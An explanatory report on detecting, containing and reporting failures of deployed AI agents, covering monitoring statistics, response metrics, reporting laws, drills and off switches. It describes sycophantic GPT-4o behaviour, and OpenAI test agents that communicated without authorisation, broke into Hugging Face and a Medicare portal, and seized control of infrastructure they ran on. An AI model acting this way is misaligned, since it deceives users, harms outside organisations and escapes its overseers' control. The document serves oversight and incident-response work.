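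On 4 July, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). They had been idling in holiday gridlock, and the blockage lasted for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). An electric car needs power for its computers and sensors even while it waits, so waiting is safe only for a limited time. The car should leave for a charger or a parking place while it still has enough power to get there.

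### What carries over to software agents

Unlike the designer of a moving car, a shop can often lengthen the time available. Suppose the refund agent's payments leave in batches, and staff can cancel any payment for 30 minutes after the agent requests it. If an automatic check finds a wrong payee within five minutes and an employee cancels the payment within another 20, the shop meets the time limit with five minutes to spare. The process fails at night, when nobody is on duty. The shop could hold overnight refunds until morning or let the check cancel suspicious ones automatically. Either would delay refunds by a few hours at most.

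Pausing is less safe once the agent has started making changes, as with the cancelled order whose refund never went out. Each unfinished step can have its own deadline, such as a discount that expires at midnight. A stalled agent can also obstruct the people who come to help, much as a stalled taxi kept an ambulance from its patient. If the agent's software has locked the order record to prevent conflicting changes, staff may be unable to open it and finish the refund.

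The shop should therefore give every urgent referral a deadline and a default action. The agent should treat the handover as complete only when an employee accepts the case, because a message can sit in a queue without anyone taking charge of it. If nobody accepts the case within an hour, the agent could release the record, put any unsent refund on hold, list the steps it has completed and tell the customer to expect a delay.

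The default action can do harm if the agent is wrong about what has happened, as the Cruise taxi was. If a refund goes through but its confirmation is lost, the agent may reinstate the order, and the customer ends up with both the sofa and the money. Before it undoes anything, the agent should check with the payment service whether the refund went through, which is the reconciliation step that Xu tested. If it cannot find out, it should leave the order and the payment as they are and ask a person to look.

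An agent can also refer cases faster than a shop's staff can settle them. A shop that receives 1,000 refund requests a week over 40 staffed hours gets about 25 an hour. If a software update renames the payer field and the agent refers every case as a precaution, an employee who needs ten minutes per case can settle only six an hour. By the end of an eight-hour day, 152 customers are waiting, and their cases will take more than 25 hours to settle. Hiring temporary staff would be slow and expensive. It would be better for the agent to group referrals by cause, so that an employee can see that they all involve the same missing field and get it repaired.

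## Monitoring a system in operation

A software update might rename the payer field that a shop's refund agent reads. If the agent then refers every case to staff, they notice within hours because their queue grows. If it instead reads the wrong field and keeps paying refunds at the usual speed, the queue stays short, and the shop will find the failure early only through monitoring. Monitoring means collecting data from a system in use to learn whether it still works as intended.

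Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that tests before launch cannot replace monitoring, because controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use. Their report for NIST draws on three workshops and 87 papers and describes the methods and even the vocabulary of monitoring as immature.

### What a monitor reads

A monitor can use six kinds of signal, which arrive at different times and miss different failures.

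| Signal | Example at the shop | When it arrives | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of messages about gifts | At once | A familiar request that the agent handles wrongly |
| Outputs | Share of requests approved, refused or referred | At once | A payment to the wrong person in place of the right one |
| Actions | Tool calls, payees and amounts | At once | A plausible payee from a faulty record |
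| Resource use | Time, cost and tool calls per request | At once | A quick, cheap mistake |
| Complaints | A customer whose money has not arrived | Hours to weeks | A mistake that nobody notices |
| Later outcomes | A bank reverses a payment | Weeks to months | A case that nobody disputes |

For agents, Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring whole sequences of actions, because each step can be ordinary even when the sequence does not fit the task. The refund agent may have good reasons to look up an order, edit the payee's details or send money, but if it does all three after a customer asks for a return label, something has gone wrong.

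Most monitoring covers only part of a system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and divided an AI system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's steps, the computers it runs on, and the business results. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. The payer-field mix-up starts in the data but affects a stranger's bank account, so a shop that monitors one layer may see the symptom without finding the cause. Tracing a fault to its cause was the difficulty the sources mentioned most often.

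### Why correct answers arrive late or never

To count errors, the shop needs the correct answer for each case, which engineers call its label or ground truth. The label for a refund may arrive weeks later, when a bank reverses the payment. In the sofa case, the former partner may not learn for months that the shop has paid someone else, and if he never asks, the shop will never get the label.

Naveed and colleagues point out that corrective action can also remove labels. If a check holds a suspicious refund and staff cancel it, no complaint will show whether the payment would have been wrong. The remaining labels come from cases the shop let through, so they are a skewed sample.

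A random audit avoids this problem. Suppose staff establish the correct payee for 50 randomly chosen refunds a week, whether or not anyone complained. If 5% of refunds are wrong, the audit has a 92% chance of finding at least one error. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 5%. Audits are therefore good for measuring common errors but will usually miss rare ones. At ten minutes per refund, this audit takes more than eight hours a week.

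### Checking one case and detecting a change across many

A check on a single case can stop a wrong refund before it is paid. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a medical example, a group of models that assesses the output of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. Checks for unfamiliar inputs, covered in an earlier section, also work on one case at a time.

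A test for change uses many cases together, so it can reveal a rise in errors too small to notice in any single case, though it cannot identify which refunds are wrong. Engineers call a lasting change of this kind drift. Drift in the inputs doesn't always make a system worse. For example, a sale may double the number of messages about lamps, and the agent may handle them all correctly. Conversely, if the shop changes its returns policy and nobody updates the agent, its answers become wrong even though the messages look the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore proposes separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for loss of performance.

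### The cumulative sum test

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard way to detect a small but lasting change. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it for industrial quality control in 1954. Researchers who study drift often call it the Page–Hinkley test, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), which uses it to check whether a model's stated probabilities still match outcomes.

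Suppose the shop handles 200 requests each working day. On a normal day, about ten customers complain about a refund, with a standard deviation of three. The shop keeps a running total $S$, which starts at zero, and updates it each day from the number of complaints $x_i$:

$$S_i=\max\big(0,\;S_{i-1}+x_i-\mu_0-K\big)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the normal average, 10, and $K$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Operators usually set $K$ to half the change they want to detect. The shop wants to detect a rise of three complaints a day, so $K$ is 1.5, and each day adds the number of complaints minus 11.5. The total never falls below zero, so a long run of good days cannot hide a later problem. The shop raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds a threshold $H$ of 12, which is four standard deviations, a common default.

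In this example, a software update on the evening of day 4 raises the average to 14 complaints a day.

| Day | Complaints | Complaints minus 11.5 | Running total $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 16 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 13 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| 9 | 15 | 3.5 | 12.5 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the fifth day after the update. An alarm that goes off only when a single day's complaints are more than three standard deviations above normal would have needed 20 complaints in one day, and no day had close to that many.

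### False alarms against delay

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. The table uses a standard approximation for normally distributed data. Its last column assumes that one real change occurs each year and causes four extra complaints a day until the alarm, that each extra complaint costs $20, and that investigating each false alarm costs $60 in staff time.

| Threshold $H$ | Working days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise from 10 to 14 | Cost per year |
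|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39 | 3.1 | $630 |
| 12 | 340 | 5.5 | $480 |
| 18 | 2,570 | 7.9 | $640 |

Each increase of six in the threshold multiplies the time between false alarms by about eight but adds only 2.4 days of delay. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on radio interference, cites the general result that explains this pattern. When the engineer knows how the data behave before and after the change, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows in proportion to it.

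*KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict patients' risk, warns against choosing an alarm threshold just because it produces no false alarms. A very high threshold can delay the alarm, and a degraded model keeps scoring patients in the meantime. Each of the study's three thresholds missed the change in at least one of the 48 test runs. The average delays exclude the runs with no alarm, so a high threshold can look faster than it is.

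The allowance $K$ matters as much as the threshold $H$. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues simulated a fall of 0.6 standard deviations in a medical AI system's daily score in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*. With $K$ at 0.6 standard deviations and $H$ at four, CUSUM took 26.5 days on average to detect the fall and gave a false alarm about every 404 days. With $K$ at one standard deviation, detection took 184 days. The allowance was then larger than the fall, so the running total tended to shrink even after performance had dropped, and CUSUM raised an alarm only after a chance run of low scores.

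Larger changes are much easier to find. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis Using CUSUM* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) simulated a drift of 1.5 standard deviations in a system that reads mammograms. CUSUM detected it in five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. It tracked the share of scans that the system classed as negative, so it needed no confirmed diagnoses. The shop could likewise monitor the share of requests that its agent approves. That would reveal an agent that had begun to approve almost everything, but not one that approved the usual share and paid the wrong people.

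CUSUM also needs a period of normal operation to calculate the average from. If the payer-field mix-up was present from the first day, the test would treat the resulting complaints as normal. An overall average can also hide a problem that affects only gifts. The shop could run a separate test for each type of order, but 20 independent tests that each give a false alarm every 340 days would together give one about every 17 days.

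### Why most alerts can be false

Checks on single cases have a different problem when failures are rare. Suppose a large company's agent handles a million cases a day, of which 100 are failures. An automatic check flags 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other cases. Each day it produces

$$0.9\times100+0.01\times999{,}900=90+9{,}999=10{,}089\ \text{alerts}$$

The check is right about 99% of all cases, but fewer than 1% of its alerts indicate real failures. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in 100,000.

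The same check would work much better for the small shop. If 50 of its 1,000 weekly refunds are wrong, the check flags 45 of them and about ten correct ones. But if a better agent makes only one mistake in 1,000 refunds, more than nine in ten alerts will be false, so the check may become nearly useless as the agent improves.

#### Reviewer capacity

At five minutes per alert, reviewing all 10,089 would take about 105 people working eight hours a day. With ten reviewers, the company can examine 960 a day. If they choose alerts at random, they will find about nine of the 100 daily failures, a real detection rate of about 9%.

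If they work through the alerts in order instead, the backlog grows by more than 9,000 a day. After 20 days, a new alert has to wait about 190 days before anyone reviews it and can act on it, even if the software flagged the failure within a second.

With so few reviewers, a check that flags fewer failures can be the better choice, so comparing detection rates alone can mislead a buyer. Suppose another check flags 70% of failures but has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It would produce about 1,070 alerts a day, from which the same ten people would find about 63 failures.

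The company could also add a second automatic check before human review, such as comparing the payee with the card company's records. If this removes 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 580 alerts remain, and the reviewers can find all 81 failures among them. The gain depends on the two checks making different mistakes.

These calculations assume that people stay attentive. A reviewer of the original alerts would see about 111 false ones for each real failure and could easily start to dismiss alerts without looking. Naveed and colleagues found that 15 of their sources reported problems with thresholds and the quality of alerts, including this kind of alert fatigue.

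### Assertions and automatic pauses

For some failures, the shop can avoid human review. A model assertion is a rule in ordinary code that every output or action should satisfy, such as the ban on refunds larger than the original price. It produces few false alarms, and the software can block a payment that breaks it. But like an operating-range check, it covers only what somebody anticipated, and it can become outdated. If the shop starts adding $10 to refunds as an apology for late deliveries, the rule will block legitimate payments until somebody changes it.

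An automatic trigger pauses a function when a measurement crosses a limit. NIST's *Measure*, part of the Playbook for its risk framework, recommends defining acceptable limits for performance and what to do when the system goes outside them. Pan and colleagues suggest stronger responses for more severe risks: extra logging, pausing, asking for human confirmation, blocking the action and isolating the system. They want these responses enforced by a separate component that the agent cannot switch off.

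A limit on total payments is probably the most useful trigger for the shop. If refunds normally come to $1,000 an hour, a $2,000 limit would stop an agent that had started to refund a whole day's orders. This would cut a possible $100,000 loss to $2,000 without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

Triggers based on averages can be slow. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) shows a Microsoft monitor that raises an incident when more than 4% of calls fail over 60 minutes. With steady traffic and no earlier failures, a complete outage would trigger it in 2.4 minutes. A 5% failure rate would take 48 minutes to trigger it, and a 3% rate never would. The monitor counts only failed calls, so it would also miss a refund paid to the wrong person through a call that succeeded.

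Automatic pauses can also fail in ways of their own:

- After Christmas, genuine refunds may exceed the hourly limit, and the trigger then stops the service when customers need it most.
- If the link that delivers complaints to the monitor breaks, the count falls to zero, which looks like excellent performance. The shop can send a test complaint every morning and raise an alarm if it doesn't arrive.
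- A paused agent makes no errors, so a trigger that restarts it when the error rate falls will soon restart it with the fault still present. A person should find the cause before payments resume.

A pause can also leave a task half finished, so the trigger should let the agent's software complete or safely hold any step in progress.

### What field studies have measured

The most informative field data come from Chen and colleagues' study of Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services, and automatic monitors detected the rest. The generative AI services also had a higher rate of false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%), and their incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate, though Microsoft withheld the absolute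 times.

Part of the difference may be because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The records also contain only failures that somebody or something eventually noticed, so the monitors' true detection rate is below 62% if any went unnoticed. Most of the serious incidents involved poor performance or failed deployments. Invalid output, which is closest to a wrong refund, accounted for 14.5%, and users often had to report it.

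Bajaj's *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents were silent, meaning that they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. In one, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline had no such policy, and no part of the system checked the chatbot's statements against the actual policy. The percentage is weak evidence because the sample is small and comes largely from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings. One of its categories is also silent by definition, and it includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not AI.

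*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends minimising the mean time to detection and combining automatic alerts with human review and user reports. This combination makes sense because people find many failures before automatic alerts do. But the mean covers only detected failures, so an operator could lower it by missing the failures that take longest to detect.

In medicine, many operators may not be collecting such figures. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* cites a 2024 review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The CUSUM delays that Prathapan and colleagues measured came from simulated changes, so they do not show how quickly a hospital would notice a real change.

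In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources presented a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated the method or tool in live operation. The evidence was especially thin for generative AI, where most of it came from vendors' claims. There appear to be no published detection rates for agents that take actions, such as paying refunds.

A shop can estimate its own monitor's detection rate from the random audit. Whenever staff find a wrong refund, they can check whether the monitor had flagged it. If the monitor flagged 30 of the 50 errors that the audits found, its detection rate is about 60%. But at two or three errors a week, the shop would need about 20 weeks to find 50, and the estimate could still be wrong by 14 percentage points in either direction.

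## Response times once a failure has occurred

If an AI agent starts sending money to the wrong people and triggers an alarm, the harm continues until somebody receives the alarm, decides what to do and cuts off the payments. Under NIST's Measure 2.6, each organisation decides which response times to measure.

### Five intervals and their clocks

A single figure for response time mixes several intervals:

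- Detection runs from the start of a failure to its discovery.
- Attribution runs from discovery until staff know which system and which fault are responsible.
- Containment runs from discovery to the end of further harm.
- Restoration runs from the end of further harm to normal service.
- Notification runs from discovery until the affected people or the authorities hear about the failure.

Attribution, containment and notification all start at discovery, so staff can work on them at the same time.

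Suppose a large retailer's refund agent starts paying 50 wrong people a minute at 9:00, after an update renames the payer field. An alert goes out at 9:40, an employee takes charge at 9:42, and payments stop at 9:50. Engineers find the renamed field at 10:30 and start to repair it. Normal service resumes at 11:50. The table applies the usual definitions of six common metrics to this incident.

| Metric | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
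|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to detect | Failure begins | Discovery | 40 minutes |
| Mean time to acknowledge | Alert goes out | A person takes charge | 2 minutes |
| Mean time to contain | Discovery | Further harm ends | 10 minutes |
| Mean time to repair | Repair work begins | Normal service resumes | 80 minutes |
| Mean time to respond | Alert goes out | Normal service resumes | 130 minutes |
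| Mean time to recover | Failure begins | Normal service resumes | 170 minutes |

MTTR can stand for mean time to repair, respond or recover, and companies do not use the terms consistently. A supplier could truthfully give its MTTR for this incident as 80 minutes or as 170, and a reader could not tell from either figure when the wrong payments stopped.

Restoration can be slow even when detection is fast. When servers behind ChatGPT lost their network connections at 11:36 p.m. on 9 June 2025, alerts reached the engineers immediately, according to OpenAI's incident write-up. Service was close to normal by 8 a.m., but the last systems did not recover until 3 p.m., more than 15 hours after the failure began.

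### How response time determines harm

If a failure causes harm at a constant rate $r$, the number of harmful cases depends only on the time to detect and the time to contain:

$$H=r\,(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{contain}})$$

The retailer's agent makes $50\times(40+10)=2{,}500$ wrong payments. If the alert had gone out after five minutes, it would have made $50\times(5+10)=750$. Resuming normal service an hour sooner would have shortened customers' wait but not reduced the number of wrong payments. Restoration time affects harm only when people depend on the service, as they do on an electricity supply.

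Staff can stop the harm before they know its cause. If the retailer's engineers had waited to find the cause first, payments would have continued until 10:30 and the total would have reached 4,500. A hasty repair can be even worse. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the US firm Knight Capital placed millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that staff had tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the losses grow faster. They could have disconnected from the market without diagnosing the fault.

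A partial measure helps if it comes quickly. Suppose the employee who takes charge at 9:42 can immediately block 80% of the wrong payments by lowering the agent's payment limit. The agent then makes 2,100 wrong payments before 9:42 and 80 in the eight minutes after it, for a total of 2,180. This prevents 320 wrong payments, far fewer than the 1,750 that earlier detection would have prevented.

### Three incidents involving OpenAI

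Few companies publish enough dates for outsiders to reconstruct how they responded to an AI failure. OpenAI has done so for two incidents, and government documents give much of the timeline for a third.

#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began sending users an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and could validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored feedback and early use for two days and had concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as they intended.

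Late that night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems.

Finding the problem depended on people reading feedback and deciding that the behaviour was unacceptable, because counting failed calls would not have revealed it. OpenAI's account does not include the number of harmful conversations, so outsiders cannot tell how much harm occurred during those days.

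#### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event or decision |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised messages between agents and unauthorised internet access |
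| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to a test, and on-call staff advise that stopping it is unnecessary |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
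| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the model family responsible, including one version that it finds only on 29 July |

The time to detect a failure depends on which event counts as the start. The alert of 19 July came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began, but 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Detection worked on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the right test. The delay came from the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI accepts, with the benefit of hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

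The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the agents' message exchange or understand its importance, although another team at the company had seen some of it in May. If OpenAI measured detection time only until any employee noticed something, its records would show a successful detection in May.

In the response on 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. During this delay, the agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

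Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had informed US federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment.

#### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government described the impact as relatively minor and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

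Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a long delay revealed by documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past training and test runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

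ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a weak justification for the full delay, since Services Australia confirmed the weakness in about five days, including a weekend and the time the message lay unread. OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later, although its review covered billions of runs and may have produced many findings to check.

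| Interval | GPT-4o | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to discovery by OpenAI | About 3 days | 8 days | Up to 54 days |
| Discovery to first containment step | Hours | 5 hours 34 minutes | The agent's access had already ended |
| Discovery to notification | Within 5 days | 1 day | At least 29 days |

Late notification can prolong a risk even after the agent has stopped. Only Services Australia could repair its portal, so anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it until the agency acted in September. In such cases, telling the affected organisation is part of containment, and an operator should not wait until its internal investigation is complete to do so.

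### Why mean times mislead

Suppose a company discovers nine incidents after five minutes each and a tenth after 54 days. Its mean time to detect is 5.4 days, which isn't close to any of the ten actual times. Its median is five minutes, which gives no indication of the 54-day delay.

The mean is also unstable from year to year. Suppose recovery times are lognormal, so most are short and a few are very long, with a median of one hour and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log scale. The true mean is about 3.1 hours. If a company calculates its mean from 20 incidents a year, the standard error is about two hours. That mean could easily fall by half the next year even if staff respond no better.

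The mean also leaves out undiscovered incidents. If the company in the first example had never reviewed its old records, it would have missed the tenth incident and reported a mean of five minutes.

The public record is also incomplete because companies can know about an incident and not disclose it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in 2026. An average response time calculated from public disclosures before then would have left that case out.

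An operator can report response times more honestly by listing the longest incidents individually and giving the share that exceeded its time limit. It should also state how it discovered each incident, because if customers and outsiders find most of the failures, a short average response time for those caught by alarms means little. The report should include open incidents, with their duration so far, since leaving them out until they end removes the slowest cases from the current figures.

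### Legal reporting deadlines

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. They start the clock at different moments, and some do not yet apply.

| Rule | Clock starts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect until the postponed high-risk duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
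| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | In use by companies that signed it |
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
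| New York's RAISE Act | The developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, in days, for doing so. It is less clear how the duty applies to an internal research model that a company never puts on the market, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

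A reporting deadline applies only if the failure meets the rule's definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" as a short list of events, most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The Medicare incident would probably not qualify, even though an agent entered a government system without permission. The refund agent's mistakes would almost certainly fall outside all four rules. However, if a wrong payment also revealed a customer's personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation could require a report within 72 hours.

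Whether a deadline has any effect can also depend on when it starts. In the Medicare case, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI discovered the access, and no deadline in the table would have started during that time. A deadline that runs from awareness would then have started by 12 August. If the deadline starts only when a company determines that an incident has occurred, the company can argue that it was still validating the facts. Starting at first suspicion would remove that argument, but regulators would receive many reports of incidents that turned out to be harmless. A short first notice that the company can correct later seems a reasonable compromise.

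None of these deadlines limits how long harm continues. At 50 wrong payments a minute, the retailer's agent would make 216,000 in 72 hours, and the retailer could report them on time while the agent kept making more. To limit the harm, a regulator would have to set a maximum time for detection and containment, as the rules for automated cars do for handing over control.

A report can still prevent later harm if its recipient can warn others or repair a weakness. But the reports in the table go to public authorities, and an authority in California may not be able to fix a website in Canberra. The Medicare case also shows that a prompt report can wait in a mailbox, so the recipient needs a response time too.

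Further rules may follow. In November 2026, the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation that officials consider time limits for reporting such incidents, but this created no legal duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

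### Response drills

An operator can measure part of its response before a real failure by running a drill. *Manage*, another part of NIST's Playbook, recommends identifying response plans, resources and the teams that will carry out the plans. The operator can use the drill to check whether these exist in practice.

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident together. This is cheap and can quickly reveal problems such as two managers each expecting the other to decide, but it doesn't show how long anything takes. The operator needs a live drill to measure that, with staff responding to a staged failure using their real tools.

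The small shop could run a drill on a Sunday night. The owner creates a test order with no real customer, has the agent attempt a refund to the wrong test account, and starts a stopwatch. The alert might go out after three minutes. The employee on call might take another 25 minutes to answer and 15 more to find the password for the payment service, for a total of 43 minutes. The owner would then know that a faster alarm could save three minutes at most, while a second person on call and an accessible password could save much more.

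Such a drill measures the time to acknowledge and contain a failure, but it gives little information about the time to detect one, because the owner chose a failure that the alarm should catch. Somebody outside the monitoring team could test detection more fairly by planting several kinds of fault without warning and recording which ones staff find. This test would still leave out kinds of failure that nobody has imagined.

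Speed is also the wrong measure when the hard part is deciding what to do, as it was for OpenAI's staff on 27 June. A useful drill would give responders ambiguous evidence and record whether they stop the system, whom they call and what they think would justify stopping it. OpenAI has since said it will define which kinds of behaviour require escalation, and who may pause a system, notify affected parties or approve the system's return to service. A drill could check whether the night shift understands those rules.

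Drills can also cover notification. Services Australia could send a test message to its public mailbox on a Thursday morning and see when somebody reads it. An operator could ask staff to find the right contact at an outside organisation and to draft a first warning within an hour.

A few successful drills are limited evidence that a company will respond to real failures in time. If it meets its time limit in all 12 monthly drills, the true share of responses that miss the limit could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. People also tend to respond faster when they expect a drill, so the company should vary the hour of its drills and hold some on holidays.

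### The dispute over a single off switch

Many people's first suggestion for containing an AI failure is an off switch. NIST's framework comes close to this in subcategory Manage 2.4, which has organisations assign responsibility for disengaging or deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. The argument for a single switch is speed, because an employee can use it without diagnosing the fault, even at night. If the retailer could stop all payments one minute after the alert instead of ten, it would avoid 450 wrong payments.

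California's legislature tried to make such a switch compulsory in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if somebody else could switch it off. The final text covered only copies under the developer's control, which largely met her objection but meant that other copies could keep running. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53 contains no such requirement.

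OpenAI's response in July shows how hard it can be to switch everything off, even inside one company. Six days after staff had reported the model family shut down, they found another version running. An off switch works only if somebody has a complete list of what it should stop and the agents can't tamper with it. By the time OpenAI began to respond on 19 July, its agents controlled part of the infrastructure they were running on, so a switch inside that infrastructure might not have worked.

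Stopping can also do damage, as when a taxi halts in a fast lane or an agent cancels an order but never sends the refund. The rule for a car after a crash also applies here, with costs counted per minute. Let $p$ be the chance that the alarm is real, $h$ the harm per minute if it is, and $d$ the cost per minute of a shutdown. Stopping while staff investigate is worthwhile when

$$p\,h>d$$

If each of the 50 wrong refunds per minute costs the retailer $20, $h$ is $1,000 a minute. If delayed refunds cost it $50 a minute ($d$), it should stop payments whenever the alarm has more than a 5% chance of being real. For an electricity supplier, $d$ could be large enough to rule out a complete shutdown.

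People may also hesitate to use a switch that stops everything. An employee who fears blame for closing the whole service will probably wait for more evidence, which lengthens the time to contain. Several smaller switches reduce this problem. The shop could let any employee stop payments above $200, or all payments, while the agent keeps answering questions. It could reserve a complete shutdown for when nobody can tell what the agent is doing. Each switch needs its own test, because blocking new payments may not cancel those already waiting in a batch.

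## Testing for safe failure before deployment

A shop can stage failures to check that an AI agent's fallbacks, payment limits and off switches work before giving the agent access to real money. Showing that serious failures will be rare is much harder, because a rare failure may not occur in any of the tests the shop has the resources to run.

### What NIST suggests

NIST's Playbook suggests actions for Measure 2.6, the part of its framework that covers safe failure. It advises organisations to use test data and simulations before they test in production. It also advises them to stress the system, with advice from experts in the field, both under likely conditions such as heavy load and beyond its known limits. A tester who pushes the refund agent beyond its limits expects it to fail and wants to see whether it stops without paying anyone.

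NIST also recommends recreating the conditions of past incidents and near misses. A new shop has no incidents of its own, but it can use those in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that NIST cites. For example, a tester could recreate the Air Canada case by asking for a refund on terms the shop has never offered and checking whether the agent invents a policy.

Another suggestion is chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately disrupt a whole system to look for unexpected reactions. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a well-known example, switches off servers at random. Organisations should also practise their incident response plans and measure how long the response takes.

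NIST asks organisations to record the range of conditions in which the system has failed safely, to widen that range over time, and to keep comparing the results with their risk tolerance. The shop itself has to choose the number of tests and the pass mark.

### A test plan for the refund agent

The shop first defines the agent's operating range as requests in English about household goods bought in the past 90 days, where the refund is at most $50 and the original card still works. For any other request, the required fallback is to issue no refund, tell the customer that a person will look at the case, and pass it to staff with the reason.

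The owner then sets the limits. No wrong payment may exceed $50, and wrong payments may cost no more than $500 a week on average. Staff must be able to stop payments within 30 minutes, while the shop can still cancel them.

| Test | Cases | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 300 different requests within the range, drawn at random from the past year | It makes no wrong payment and settles at least 70% without staff |
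| Out-of-range requests | 100 invented cases, including closed cards, concert tickets, messages in Portuguese and the sofa | It pays nothing and refers every case with the correct reason |
| Past incidents | The gift lamp, the renamed payer field, the invented refund policy | It makes no wrong payment and no false promise |
| Injected faults | Each type of fault, affecting 5%, 20% and 50% of tool calls | It pays nobody twice, pays no wrong person and puts unfinished refunds on hold |
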